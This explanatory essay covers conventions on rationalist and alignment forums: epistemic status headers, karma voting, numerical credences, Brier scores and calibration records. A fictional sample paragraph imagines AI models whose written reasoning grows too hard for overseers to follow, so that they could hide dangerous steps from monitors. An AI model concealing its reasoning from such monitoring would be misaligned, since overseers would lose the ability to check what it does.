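# Rationalist writing conventions in alignment forum posts

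## The forums, the community behind them and the basic terms

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, especially very capable ones, act as people intend. Some alignment research appears in journals and at conferences, but a great deal is posted on public web forums, above all LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Posts there follow conventions that readers of ordinary scientific prose will find odd. Writers open with a note on how sure they are, give probabilities for events that have no track record, name the belief their view depends on, restate the other side's case in its best form, and say what would change their minds. These conventions come from the rationalist community, a loose network of people and blogs centred on LessWrong. Its members try to improve their reasoning with ideas from probability and psychology. The conventions may make informal writing more honest and better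 calibrated, or they may mainly show that the author belongs to the community.

### Three forums

LessWrong is the oldest of the forums. According to LessWrong's FAQ, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2006, about how to form more accurate beliefs despite overconfidence and wishful thinking. Yudkowsky moved to a new community site, LessWrong, in 2009. His roughly 700 blog posts from that period are known as the Sequences, and regulars still expect one another to know the main ideas. The current version of the site dates from 2017. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, built it, according to the EA Forum's *Lightcone Infrastructure* entry.

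In a fundraising post of December 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that LessWrong had almost twice as many visitors in 2025 as in earlier years, and 748 posts in November alone. It also claimed that LessWrong's ideas had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. An organisation asking for donations has an incentive to believe this, but the site's writing habits would be worth examining even if the claim were only partly true.

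The Alignment Forum is smaller and more selective than LessWrong. It replaced an earlier site, the Agent Foundations Forum. The EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry dates the trial version to 10 July 2018 and the official launch to 29 October 2018. The LessWrong team maintains the site, which shares its software, database and user accounts with LessWrong. Everything on the Alignment Forum appears automatically on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post reaches the Alignment Forum only if somebody with the right to do so promotes it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, set out these rules at the launch in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018).

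According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, some 50 to 100 people could post there without review and promote the posts of others in 2021. A job in alignment research does not by itself earn membership. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, one administrator listed the usual routes: writing LessWrong comments that members promote, doing alignment work that the administrator already knows and thinks good, or attending certain events. Anyone else can submit a text and expect an answer within three days, and in the meantime it appears on LessWrong. Although few people become members, the standard for content is relaxed. As a rule of thumb, a thought worth raising with a colleague in the lab is welcome. Polished results and early hunches can therefore appear in the same list and look alike, so readers need some way to tell them apart.

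The Effective Altruism Forum, or EA Forum, serves a neighbouring movement that tries to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members worry about AI, and authors often post the same text there and on LessWrong. The forum opened in 2014 and relaunched on new software in 2018 with the support of the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Forum* entry. The person running it left in 2026 and wrote in a farewell post, *Moving on from the EA Forum*, that drama drew the most engagement and produced the worst comment threads, and that they no longer trusted the community to correct itself. This is one manager's impression of a sister site, but they had watched the numbers for years and had no obvious motive to disparage it.

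LessWrong relies less on trust, and its moderators read every newcomer's first post or comment before it goes live. They display rejected submissions, without the username, where anyone can check the decision. LessWrong's guide for new users lists a grasp of the site's "rationality fundamentals", such as probabilistic reasoning and curiosity about where one might be wrong, among the things that help a first submission get accepted. Moderators hold posts about AI to a higher standard, and LessWrong's policy bars first-time writers from submitting any AI output. The motive is clear, since Lightcone reported that the volume of new content more than tripled in 2025 and that much of it broke the site's rules on machine-written text. As a side effect, the review gives newcomers a reason to write in probabilities whether or not that helps anyone.

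### What votes do

Readers on all three forums vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is the item's karma. LessWrong asks people to vote up what they want to see more of and down what they want to see less of. A writer's karma is the total score of everything they have posted. The homepage ranks the latest posts by both karma and age, so a well-liked post stays near the top for longer. The software also limits how often heavily downvoted users can post.

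Votes on LessWrong count for more when they come from users with more karma. According to the scale that jimrandomh and others give, an ordinary vote is worth one point, or two from a user with at least 1,000 karma. Holding the button down casts a "strong vote", which is worth 1 point from a beginner, 6 at 1,000 karma, 10 at 25,000 and 16 at 500,000. The average LessWrong post in November 2025 scored 27.8, excluding posts from a blogging residency that Lightcone ran that month, so two strong votes from users with 25,000 karma would make up most of an average post's score.

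Critics say that weighting votes by karma encourages conformity. *Revisiting the karma system*, a post about the EA Forum, argues that the users with the most karma tend to be the most active and so, probably, the most committed. Posts that flatter the group already get more attention, it says, and giving insiders heavier votes multiplies the effect. When EA Forum users debated the matter in *Vote power should scale with karma*, both sides relied on anecdotes. One user complained that a couple of heavy downvotes can bury a reasonable comment. Another, who usually agreed with the crowd about posts that had fallen below zero, replied that weighted votes help to keep moderation sustainable.

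A separate worry is that one vote has to express both approval and agreement. Oliver Habryka, who heads LessWrong, wrote in *Thoughts on voting as approve/disapprove and agree/disagree* that a reader may want to encourage an author but also warn others that the argument has a serious flaw. Since many people upvote what they agree with, arguments for conclusions that readers already hold have a strong advantage. By July 2022 LessWrong had added a separate agreement vote to comments. The EA Forum copied it, and according to its guide, agreement votes there don't affect the author's karma. LessWrong introduced the split only for comments, so a long alignment essay still got a single score that mixed the two judgements.

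*The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of 11 million posts from 100 Reddit communities, found that tentative wording lowered a post's chances of a high score, while each standard deviation increase in clarity raised the odds by about 40%. The result may not hold on LessWrong, whose guide recommends the site to people who like "acknowledging and quantifying uncertainty". But it suggests that readers on a forum that rewards expressions of doubt behave differently from most internet readers.

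### Why alignment research writes this way

The name LessWrong sums up most of the community's philosophy, which is that nobody will ever be right about everything, but a person can be wrong about fewer things. If some of a person's beliefs are surely mistaken, it makes sense to hold them with degrees of confidence and to correct them easily and often. The site's guide therefore promises applause for saying "oops" and prefers "a 1% chance or lower" to "extremely unlikely".

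Alignment was part of LessWrong from the start, since Yudkowsky founded the site partly in the hope that better reasoning would help people think about AI. Readers who came for the essays on bias stayed to argue about AI. For years there was hardly anywhere else to learn the subject. Lightcone recalls that in 2017 an outsider could not learn the field from public material, or needed more than 200 hours to do it, because so much of it was passed on in conversations with a few researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a broader pattern in which researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem, and may have lost some of academia's strengths when they left its problems behind.

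One of those strengths is outside checking. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in substance, but none of the ten cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim. The sample is very small and had a single coder, and by Navaie's own interval the true share of papers with such checks could be as high as 28%. It also included only papers, and forum posts go through even less formal review. But if the pattern holds, readers of alignment research depend heavily on what authors report about their own confidence.

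### Five terms

A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, such as a 20% chance of rain tomorrow. *Calibration* is how closely such probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it rains on about 20 of them, so one day's weather is not enough to judge her calibration.

To *update* is to change a credence in response to evidence or argument, as in "The barometer fell, so I now say 43%." A 20% chance of rain means odds of 1 to 4. If the barometer falls three times as often before rainy days as before dry ones, seeing it fall multiplies those odds by three. They become 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. If the barometer fell equally often before both kinds of day, the multiplier would be one and the forecast should not change.

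A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim, such as "may" in "the drug may help" as opposed to "the drug helps". A *booster*, such as "clearly", strengthens that commitment. A *signal* is behaviour from which others infer something about the person, whatever its literal content. For example, when a dinner guest uses the word "Bayesian", others may infer which blogs he reads. Signals can be sincere, but LessWrong's guide treats them with caution. It describes beliefs as a matter of what one expects to observe, and contrasts this with beliefs that serve to show group affiliation.

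### A sample paragraph

Here is a fictional opening to an alignment post, with a label after each convention.

> Epistemic status: fairly confident, after three weeks of reading and two small experiments, but nobody who trains large models has checked this. (*Epistemic status*) Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies search that text for signs of bad behaviour. I put 70% on at least one leading AI company announcing by the end of 2028 that it no longer relies on this check. (*Probability*) My forecast depends on the belief that further training will make the written reasoning harder for people to follow. If I gave that up, I would give up the forecast. (*Crux*) Critics tend to say that models are too weak to hide anything. The argument has a better form: a model may be too weak to finish any task hard enough to be dangerous without writing the steps down.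 I think that is true today and will stop being true as models improve. (*Steelman*) If outside testers can still follow the reasoning of most leading models at the end of 2027, I will go down to 40%. (*Update condition*)

An epistemic status is a short note at the top of a post in which the author states how confident they are in it and why. A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change a person's view on the disputed question. To steelman an argument is to answer a stronger version of it than its author gave. An update condition is an observation or argument that the author says would change their mind. In this paragraph, the update condition bears directly on the crux, as it should, though many authors name one without the other.

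A reader who knows that the forecast rests on two small experiments, with no expert check, should rely on it less. The reader can compare the 70% with their own estimate and, in 2029, with the facts. They may also learn a new objection from the steelman.

The rest concerns the author, who seems careful, admits a gap, has read the critics, and knows how people on LessWrong begin a post. The same words can inform readers about both the argument and the author, and they can do one well while failing at the other. The barometer calculation applies here too. If authors wrote "fairly confident" equally often above good and bad arguments, the phrase should not change a reader's credence in the argument, however much it revealed about the author's community.

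What readers know about an author can also affect how much they believe a claim. TsviBT argues in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) that a person who asserts something in public should stake some reputation on it. Readers then track that person's reliability, perhaps treating remarks that began "this is just a guess" separately. On this view, "fairly confident" means more from someone whose earlier "fairly confident" posts proved right. The essay influenced LessWrong's 2026 policy on AI-written text, which requires authors to put a language model's output in marked blocks. The moderators worried that a reader might ask why an author is so confident of a sentence, and that the author might reread it and realize they aren't.

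## Epistemic status headers

The invented post on AI reasoning opened with how confident the author was ("fairly confident"), some grounds for that confidence, and an admission that no expert had checked the work. Many real headers contain only one of these. "Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge", so an author can include anything that affects how well they know what they are talking about, such as their training, a deadline, who pays them, or being hungry when they wrote the post.

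An epistemic status header can give the grounds for a claim as well as the author's confidence in it, stated in numbers or words. An author who writes "Epistemic status: this is in the textbooks" gives a reason to believe the claim but no probability. Readers must supply the probability themselves, and someone who trusts physics textbooks more than nutrition textbooks will supply a different one for each subject. A bare "90%" omits the grounds. If two people contradict each other about physics and both are 90% sure, their numbers don't help a reader decide between them. It would be more useful to know that one of them teaches physics and the other is self-taught.

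Many people on the forums use "epistemic status" to mean "confidence level" anyway. Others would drop the phrase. A note that begins "I'm fairly sure of this, but I'm not an economist" works as well without that label, and newcomers would understand it.

### From belief tags to free text

The header began as a way to maintain old web pages. In *Epistemic State* (2011), the blogger muflax explained that he wanted to keep texts he had changed his mind about, but worried that readers would think he still endorsed them. He therefore marked each page to show whether he still believed it, partly believed it or had never believed it. The marker accounted for changes in his views over time but didn't show how strong the evidence was.

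The essayist Gwern uses the marker to rate his confidence on a scale. In *About This Website*, he says that he stole the idea from muflax. He kept muflax's tags for pages that make no ordinary claims, such as "log" for collections of data or links. For other pages, he uses eight words: certain, highly likely, likely, possible, unlikely, highly unlikely, remote and impossible. He adapted them from Kesselman's list of "estimative words", which intelligence analysts use to express probability.

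Gwern's tag expresses how well-supported an essay is, or how likely its overall ideas are to be right. These can differ, since a careless page arguing that smoking causes cancer would have an almost certain thesis but almost no support. Gwern uses separate tags for how complete a page is and how important its topic is. Rice, who also runs a personal website, copied Gwern's eight words. The site has a second notice warning readers that a page is a draft, and Rice credits that to Gwern too in *Status*.

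The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, whose blog Slate Star Codex many rationalists read, took the idea from Gwern but replaced the fixed words with free text, according to the user quanticle in the comments on Raemon's *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status* (2018). (Raemon is Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong team member.) quanticle says Alexander used the header mainly as a disclaimer on wildly speculative posts, and others then took it as permission to joke. Gwern's own page also credits muflax, but the link from Gwern to Alexander depends on quanticle's account. Some people have guessed instead that the phrase plays on the mood lines of old LiveJournal posts ("current mood: busy"), though muflax's page makes that less likely.

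The header then spread well beyond the forums. Krycho added it to a personal blog and, in *Epistemic Status*, described it as shamelessly stolen from the rationalist community, naming LessWrong, Slate Star Codex and the blogger Sarah Constantin. Its purpose had changed as it spread. muflax used it to tell readers whether he still held a view, Gwern uses it to show how probable he thinks a view is, and Alexander used it for whatever he wanted to tell readers.

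### Reporting effort instead of confidence

By the end of 2016, Raemon thought the header had caught on and wanted to improve it. His *Epistemic Effort* (2016) proposed that authors report the steps they took to check a claim. His examples start with "thought about it musingly" and five minutes of serious, timed thought. They go on to a conversation with someone whose judgement the author respects, a plan for an empirical test, a model that makes predictions, an actual test, a literature review and, at the top, a randomised controlled trial.

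A header that describes the work behind a post is easier to hold an author to than one that states a confidence level. An author who claims a literature review but never did one has lied, whereas hardly anyone could prove that "fairly confident" was false. A description such as "I ran one small test" also leaves less room for differing interpretations. One commenter said that intelligence agencies had worked hard on words such as "likely", only to discover that their analysts meant very different probabilities by them.

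Raemon was mainly concerned with authors. He argued that people put more work into thinking well if the first step is easy, they see others taking it and someone rewards them for it. He admitted that he had drawn these ideas from game design and some books on habits, and had tested none of them. His own header reported five minutes of serious thought, some thought about how to test the idea, 45 minutes of writing and more than 80% confidence that the experiment was worth trying. He had planned two quick paragraphs, but felt obliged to follow his own advice and spent longer on the post. If that happens often, a header can improve a post even when every reader skips it. But this is only one case, reported by the person who invented the practice.

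Commenters on *Epistemic Effort* found several weaknesses. One argued that effort is a poor guide to quality across authors, since five minutes of thought about economics from the economist Robin Hanson may beat five hours from an average undergraduate. Raemon replied that readers who know Hanson's record can give his five minutes more weight, but this doesn't help readers who don't know it. Another commenter objected that the list mixed hard thinking with testing, since a person can spend weeks on an idea without checking it against the facts, or run a simple test without much thought. This commenter preferred a scale of how hard it would be to prove the idea wrong, from "trivial" (most people could do it in minutes) to "never". Raemon accepted part of the point and edited the post to clarify that the steps should move quickly towards evidence that is hard to fake.

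He himself had foreseen another danger, that authors might go through the motions by trying something on a couple of people and calling it a randomised trial. Some steps are also more informative to readers than others. If nearly everyone on a forum thinks for five minutes before posting, a header that reports those five minutes can't help readers distinguish good posts from bad ones.

### The menu that LessWrong considered

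In August 2018 Raemon suggested adding the header to the form for submitting posts. Authors would choose one of four options and could add a comment. "Exploratory" was for brainstorming and early ideas, and would invite gentler, more playful criticism. "My best guess" was for ideas that authors were pretty sure of and ready to have seriously criticised. "Authoritative" was for clear claims with good evidence that readers could inspect. The fourth option was to leave the field empty, for posts that fitted none of these.

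In the comments, quanticle argued for fixed labels because readers could then compare posts quickly and software could filter them. Vladimir Nesov compared choosing a label to taking a multiple-choice test in which every answer is slightly wrong and the candidate has to affirm one. quanticle replied that losing nuance hurts the writer but helps the reader. As a compromise, quanticle would have allowed about 140 characters of explanation, but only after the author had picked a label. Oliver Habryka said the team had roughly that in mind.

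quanticle's sharper complaint was that free text had become a "bonus field" in which authors showed off their wit and subversiveness. The evidence was anecdotal, though colourful: a friend of quanticle's kept an entire Tumblr blog of epistemic statuses that had nothing epistemic about them. Raemon agreed that witty headers had become more common over the past year. He wanted to discourage them without forcing every author into a single list. Adam Zerner saw less of a problem. Even the single word "casual", he argued, suggests that the author did little research and isn't especially sure, because an author with strong confidence or strong doubts would probably have mentioned them.

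Said Achmiz replied that such inferences depend on shared background, which he still lacked distressingly often despite having read the community's writing since before LessWrong existed. He thought free text was fine for a tight-knit, insular community but bad for writing that claims to address the public. Another user, Slider, had seen the headers in random posts and couldn't tell how to take them, concluding, "I don't know what these people are doing, so I can't really participate". One confused reader is weak evidence about others, but a header that only insiders can interpret doesn't help the readers who most need help judging a post.

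The commenter Pattern showed how many jobs the header was already doing. Authors used it to state:

- whether they believed the idea or were only floating it;
- how well they knew the subject;
- that the confident tone was a matter of style;
- how reliable the underlying science was;
- that they were not a doctor and took no responsibility;
- instructions, such as who should skip the post or what to try before reading on.

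Only some of these are relevant to whether the post's main claim is true. The labels "exploratory" and "authoritative" could replace the first item, but an author would still need a sentence to warn readers about a field with a poor replication record.

The labels also drew practical objections. ESRogs asked whether Raemon had tried them on a sample of existing posts, and he hadn't. Chris Leong pointed out that a header uses up the few lines of preview that persuade people to open a post. Authors who wrote on their own blogs first would have to add a label when they copied the text to LessWrong. Gordon Seidoh Worley, who found the headers weird and felt they copied Alexander, thought writers should express their confidence properly in the text instead. Raemon answered that some people think better when they write boldly. Constantin had recently published a post that sounded much surer than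 she was, and had explained that worrying about sounding modest made it harder to think. Such writers could keep the bold prose and state their doubts in a header.

The 2026 style guide for Gwern's site calls for "analytic, declarative, and unhedged" prose, with probabilities expressed in Kesselman's words.

LessWrong doesn't appear to have built the menu, and authors still write their headers in their own words. Some alignment researchers did read the proposal, and two long surveys of the field, *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* and *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, link to it. One later commenter suggested adding a "synthetic" or "machine-generated" status. LessWrong's 2026 rule that authors must put a language model's output in marked blocks does something similar. It is much easier to apply than a menu of confidence levels, because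 authors know whether a machine wrote a paragraph, while the line between "exploratory" and "my best guess" is subjective.

### Klein's objection

Ezra Klein, the journalist who co-founded Vox, worried about bold prose under a modest header. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, he said he appreciated that Alexander and others would put "epistemic status, 60%" above 5,000 words of "super aggressive argumentation", but he doubted the effect. Readers might become more careful, or they might decide that such a self-critical author deserved complete belief. As an editor, he had noticed that claims seem more convincing in a chart, and he suspected that presenting made-up numbers as probabilities makes them look official in the same way.

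Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, replied that any large group contains people who need this criticism and people who have almost the opposite fault, and Klein agreed. This reply limits how many authors the objection applies to, but it doesn't address how the label affects readers.

An author can sincerely state 60% confidence in the header and still write forceful paragraphs. Suppose an argument has five steps, all of which must hold, and the author is 90% sure of each, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The author can therefore argue forcefully for every step and still think the conclusion only somewhat more likely than not. Readers who find each step persuasive may well overestimate the conclusion, and the header then corrects that mistake.

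Klein would be right if a label of "60%" made readers 80% confident. A reader who moves from 30% to 60% because a reliable author said "60%" has done nothing wrong, even though the label raised their trust. Klein had impressions but no measurements, and only experiments on readers could show how often they become more confident than the label says they should be.

Authors could make the number harder to misuse in two ways. The first is to attach it to the weakest step of the argument. An author might write that the case for working on AI before other causes depends on a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid jump in AI abilities, and that they put 60% on that. Readers then know which step to challenge. The second is to report a change in confidence. "This evidence moved me from 40% to 60%" describes a shift in odds from 2:3 to 3:2, which means the author thinks the evidence is 2.25 times as likely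 if the claim is true as if it is false. Readers who start from different odds can apply that multiplier to their own, or dispute it. Some EA Forum authors simply explain their tone. One warned that they had removed most "weasel words" for clarity, and that readers should not take this as a sign of great confidence.

### Licence to publish

Klein looked at how headers affect readers, while the software developer and blogger Devon Zuegel defended them for how they help writers. In *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, Zuegel (2018) describes an essay she had written about Singapore, which argued that totalitarian government might make sense at a very small scale. She had researched it well but could argue the opposite just as well, so it sat in a folder for years. She later told a friend about the idea quite happily, because in conversation she could add that she didn't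 really believe it, and a header let her add the same caveat in print.

Zuegel says that headers let people explore odd ideas without staking their identity on them and make it less humiliating to be wrong. Headers also help readers follow the author's reasoning and find exactly where they disagree. A commenter on Raemon's 2016 post had already said that people who lack social confidence find it easier to join a discussion if they can mark their contribution "not confident".

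She says readers praised her for the headers, which she found hilarious because she had adopted them as a trick for publishing half-baked ideas. This is a small piece of evidence for Klein's view, since readers saw a virtue in something she had started doing for convenience.

Zuegel also openly acknowledges that stating her low effort at the top lets her publish a piece that more work would clearly improve. That may be a good trade for a personal blog. On a forum with thousands of readers, an hour the author saves can take up many hours of readers' time, unless the right people use the header to skip the post. But a forum that accepts only finished thoughts loses essays like the one in Zuegel's folder, and in a young field some of those may be worth having.

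### Real headers

A header is useful to the extent that it gives readers information they couldn't get from the post itself. Krycho's announcement of the new blog feature has the status "extremely confident". The post contains a fact about a website and the opinion that people online sound surer than they are. Readers can tell from the text that the author means it, so the header adds almost nothing.

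Raemon opened the 2018 proposal with "My best guess", and added that he had talked to "like 2-3 people" and that it had felt good to each of them. Readers could not have learned from the body that so few people had seen the idea or that nobody had argued against it. But the header didn't mention a check that Raemon had not made, and ESRogs had to ask about it. The label is also ambiguous, because under the proposed menu "my best guess" would mean that the author was pretty sure, while in ordinary English it can mean that the author is guessing.

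Zuegel stated high confidence about her own experience and "mid-high" confidence that it generalises to others. Separating the two helps because her essay moves from one to the other without any change of tone. But "mid-high" covers several general claims of very different strength. It is easy to believe that a header gets some people to publish more. The claim that headers build empathy between reader and author is much bolder, and Zuegel supports it only with her own reasoning.

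An EA Forum author writing about information security consultants reported one year in a junior role, five projects for five clients and supportive feedback from a handful of colleagues, but gave no probability. Without these details, a reader might have assumed the author was a veteran. Such facts are more useful than an adjective because readers can decide for themselves how much weight to give five projects.

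Another EA Forum post, about raising standards on that forum, came with a warning that it used one small random sample and one hard data source and was otherwise subjective. From a sample of 20 highly upvoted posts, the author guessed that about 30% of such posts had significant reasoning problems, with a 90% interval from 10% to 50%. The wide interval already makes the limits of the small sample clear, so the header is most useful for disclosing that the rest of the post is opinion. Readers could otherwise miss this, because proposals for reform tend to sound equally firm throughout.

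A third EA Forum author said that engaging with the forum was their job and that a few people had read the argument and agreed, and concluded that they were more confident than usual. The job is relevant because it gives the author both expertise and an interest in the outcome. Readers can interpret "more confident than usual" only if they know how confident this author usually is.

A single header works least well for long alignment essays, because they mix so many kinds of claim. Even the invented post on AI reasoning has this problem, though it is only one paragraph long. "Fairly confident" covers an observation anyone can check, a forecast with its own 70%, and the crux, which is a prediction about the effects of further training. A reader can't tell whether the two small experiments tested the crux or something else. Some authors add a separate note at the start of a weaker section,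 for instance to warn that they spent less time on it. In the invented post, a few words next to the prediction about training would have helped more than anything at the top.

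## Numerical confidence and whether it can be checked

The invented post on AI reasoning gave a 70% chance that a leading AI company would announce by the end of 2028 that it no longer relies on reading its models' written reasoning. If no company announces this, that alone won't show that the author was wrong. By giving 70%, the author commits to being right about 70% of the time across all the claims they make at that confidence. They should also be willing to risk up to $7 to win $3 on this one.

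Gwern reports in *Prediction Markets* that in 2012 he gave Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan novel a 5% chance of winning a Hugo, a science fiction award, by 2017. He staked $100 against Yudkowsky's $5 that it wouldn't, and won. He calls a bet "a tax on bullshit" because betting costs people more when they don't believe what they say.

A probability also needs a claim that somebody can judge. Gwern found that most of his own beliefs failed this test, and that even the concrete-looking ones "wiggle and squirm" when he tried to pin them down. He recommends imagining a hostile version of oneself, raised with the opposite politics, and wording the prediction so that this person would look ridiculous if they disputed the result. "The globe will warm by 1°F" fails because it has no date and no judge. Predicting an average rise of at least 1.0°F, according to the next report of the UN's climate panel,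 is much better. The invented forecast would also need work, because it doesn't define which companies are "leading" or whether a company that keeps the check as one of several still "relies" on it.

### The Brier score

A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score. For one claim it is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the claim comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A claim at 80% costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it comes true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything pays 0.25 each time.

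Under this rule, authors minimize their expected penalty by stating their honest probabilities. Suppose that an author's claims on some subject come true 60% of the time. If the author says 80%, the average penalty is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28. If the author says 60%, it is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Exaggerating reduces the penalty on claims that come true, but the added penalty on claims that fail outweighs this. Even saying 50% every time would give a lower average penalty than saying 80%, at 0.25.

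The general formula shows why. If claims come true with frequency q, stating p costs on average

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The author can reduce only the first term, which is zero when p equals q, because the second depends only on how uncertain the events are. The score penalizes underconfidence as much as overconfidence, so an author who says 40% about claims that come true 60% of the time also scores 0.28.

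The Brier score also rewards forecasts that distinguish one day from another, which calibration doesn't measure. In a city where it rains on one day in five, a forecaster who says 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The statistics blog Minimally Sufficient (2016) contrasts this forecaster with one who gets tips from a time traveller. The traveller rolls a 20-sided die and lies about the event only on a 1, so the second forecaster says either 95% or 5%. Over a handful of events this forecaster may look miscalibrated, since all the 95% claims will probably come true. But in the rainy city the tips would bring the average Brier score down to about 0.05, compared with 0.16 for saying 20% every day.

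Brier scores on different questions are hard to compare. Someone who gives every event a 2% chance, when 2% of them happen, scores about 0.02, which looks excellent but requires no insight into any particular event. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, an analysis of a play-money betting site, therefore uses a "skill score", which is 1 − Brier/(b(1 − b)), where b is the share of the events that happened. A perfect forecaster gets 1 and a forecaster who knows only the base rate gets 0. The site's thinly traded markets scored close to 0. Readers learn little from an author's low Brier score unless they also know how hard the questions were.

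### How slowly miscalibration appears

If an author makes 50 claims at 80% confidence, chance will push the share that comes true above or below 80%, even if the author is perfectly calibrated. The typical size of this variation, the standard error, is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 5.7 percentage points, so any share from roughly 69% to 91% would be unsurprising. An overconfident author whose claims have only a 70% chance of coming true will land in that range more often than not.

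A reader would need about 137 claims stated at 80% confidence to detect that only 70% of such claims come true. This assumes the conventional 5% risk of wrongly judging a well-calibrated author overconfident or underconfident, and an 80% chance of detecting the overconfidence. An author who made three such claims per post would have to write 46 posts, and readers would have to wait for all the claims to resolve.

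The 137 claims must also be independent. If ten forecasts all depend on AI progressing quickly, they will tend to succeed or fail together, so they may provide little more evidence about the author's calibration than one forecast would. Most alignment posts make only a few claims. Many of those resolve years later or never, and no one could score a forecast of human extinction if it came true. So although calibration can be checked in principle, readers will never have enough data to check it for most authors on the forums.

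### Scored records

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Track your calibration*, introduced LessWrong readers to PredictionBook, a website where users record predictions and see, for example, how often the ones they gave a 70% chance come true. He expected users to have trouble thinking of good short-term predictions and carrying on when the results are discouraging, "as they probably will be".

Gwern became the site's main user. He has recorded more than 1,628 predictions there, of which more than 383 have an outcome. Early on he was overconfident about claims he rated at 95% or more and underconfident about those between 60% and 90%. He had given a 5% chance to the rating agency S&P downgrading US government debt in 2011. When it happened and pundits explained why the agencies had never deserved much trust, he couldn't pretend he had seen it coming, because he had written down his scepticism.

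Gwern also competed in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study funded by a US intelligence agency. In his group he came 28th of 204 in the first season, 184th of 245 in the second and 41st of 343 in the fourth. He blames the second-season result on a clumsy new interface that discouraged him from taking part. If he is right, a good record is weaker evidence about a forecast made with little effort, which is a reason to report effort as well as confidence. The subject matters too. Gwern's largest set of open predictions, more than 207, concerned unreleased films and comics in the Japanese series *Evangelion*. Good results there would be weak evidence that he is calibrated about AI.

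Scott Alexander has published predictions at the start of most years since 2014 and scored them afterwards. In Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions*, he turned every claim below 50% into its opposite, so that "10% likely" became "90% likely not to happen", and counted how many came true. The table compares his results with those of LessWrong's 2012 survey, which asked readers to guess Thomas Bayes's birth year to within 20 years and say how sure they were.

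| Stated confidence | Astral Codex Ten, 2020: came true | *2012 survey results*: answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| about 50% | 2 of 9 (22%) | 17% of 118 people |
| about 60% | 8 of 16 (50%) | 20% of 62 people |
| about 70% | 15 of 21 (71%) | 26% of 34 people |
| about 80% | 14 of 22 (64%) | 36% of 33 people |
| about 90% | 16 of 19 (84%) | 60% of 20 people |

Alexander concluded that he had been about 10% overconfident in 2020, after being 4% underconfident in 2019. The evidence is thinner than it looks. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who made 22 independent claims at 80% would do as badly as 14 out of 22 about 6% of the time. And his claims weren't independent. He traced most of his mistakes to two misjudgements, about how long Covid lockdowns would last and about a dispute with The New York Times that upended his plans. (The 50% row means little in his case, because he could have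 worded each of those claims the other way round.)

He also wondered whether the unusual year explained his apparent overconfidence. A forecaster who allows for rare upheavals should look slightly underconfident in ordinary years and badly overconfident in the occasional extraordinary one. This reasoning is sound, but an overconfident forecaster could give the same explanation, and it would take many more years to tell the two apart.

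The survey figures look far worse. Alexander, who ran the survey under the name Yvain, called them "atrocious". He hoped that newcomers were to blame, but the roughly 210 people with at least two years in the community and 100 karma did about as badly. Commenters objected that one question put to a thousand people is still a sample of one question. If it is harder than it looks, nearly everyone will seem overconfident. This question, about the year of Bayes's birth, was harder than it looked. He was born in 1701, and three-quarters of respondents guessed 1710 or later. One commenter had worked backwards from Bayes's famous essay, assuming that he was in his thirties when it came out, but it was published after his death. The survey therefore can't show how well calibrated LessWrong readers are in general, and neither can the previous year's results, which Alexander had found encouraging.

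### The persuasion tournament

The largest test of forecasts about AI risk took place outside LessWrong. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* divides the 169 participants into experts on particular threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively.

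By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress than actually happened. The next table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that AI systems achieved, from the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
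|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gives a Brier score of 0.95 and 8.6% gives 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. All four outcomes depended on how fast AI improved, so the forecasting errors are closer to one mistake than to four. But that mistake was large, and it concerned the subject that alignment writers care about most.

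The participants overestimated progress in green technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute points out that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or slow-moving quantities, which such formulas predict well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

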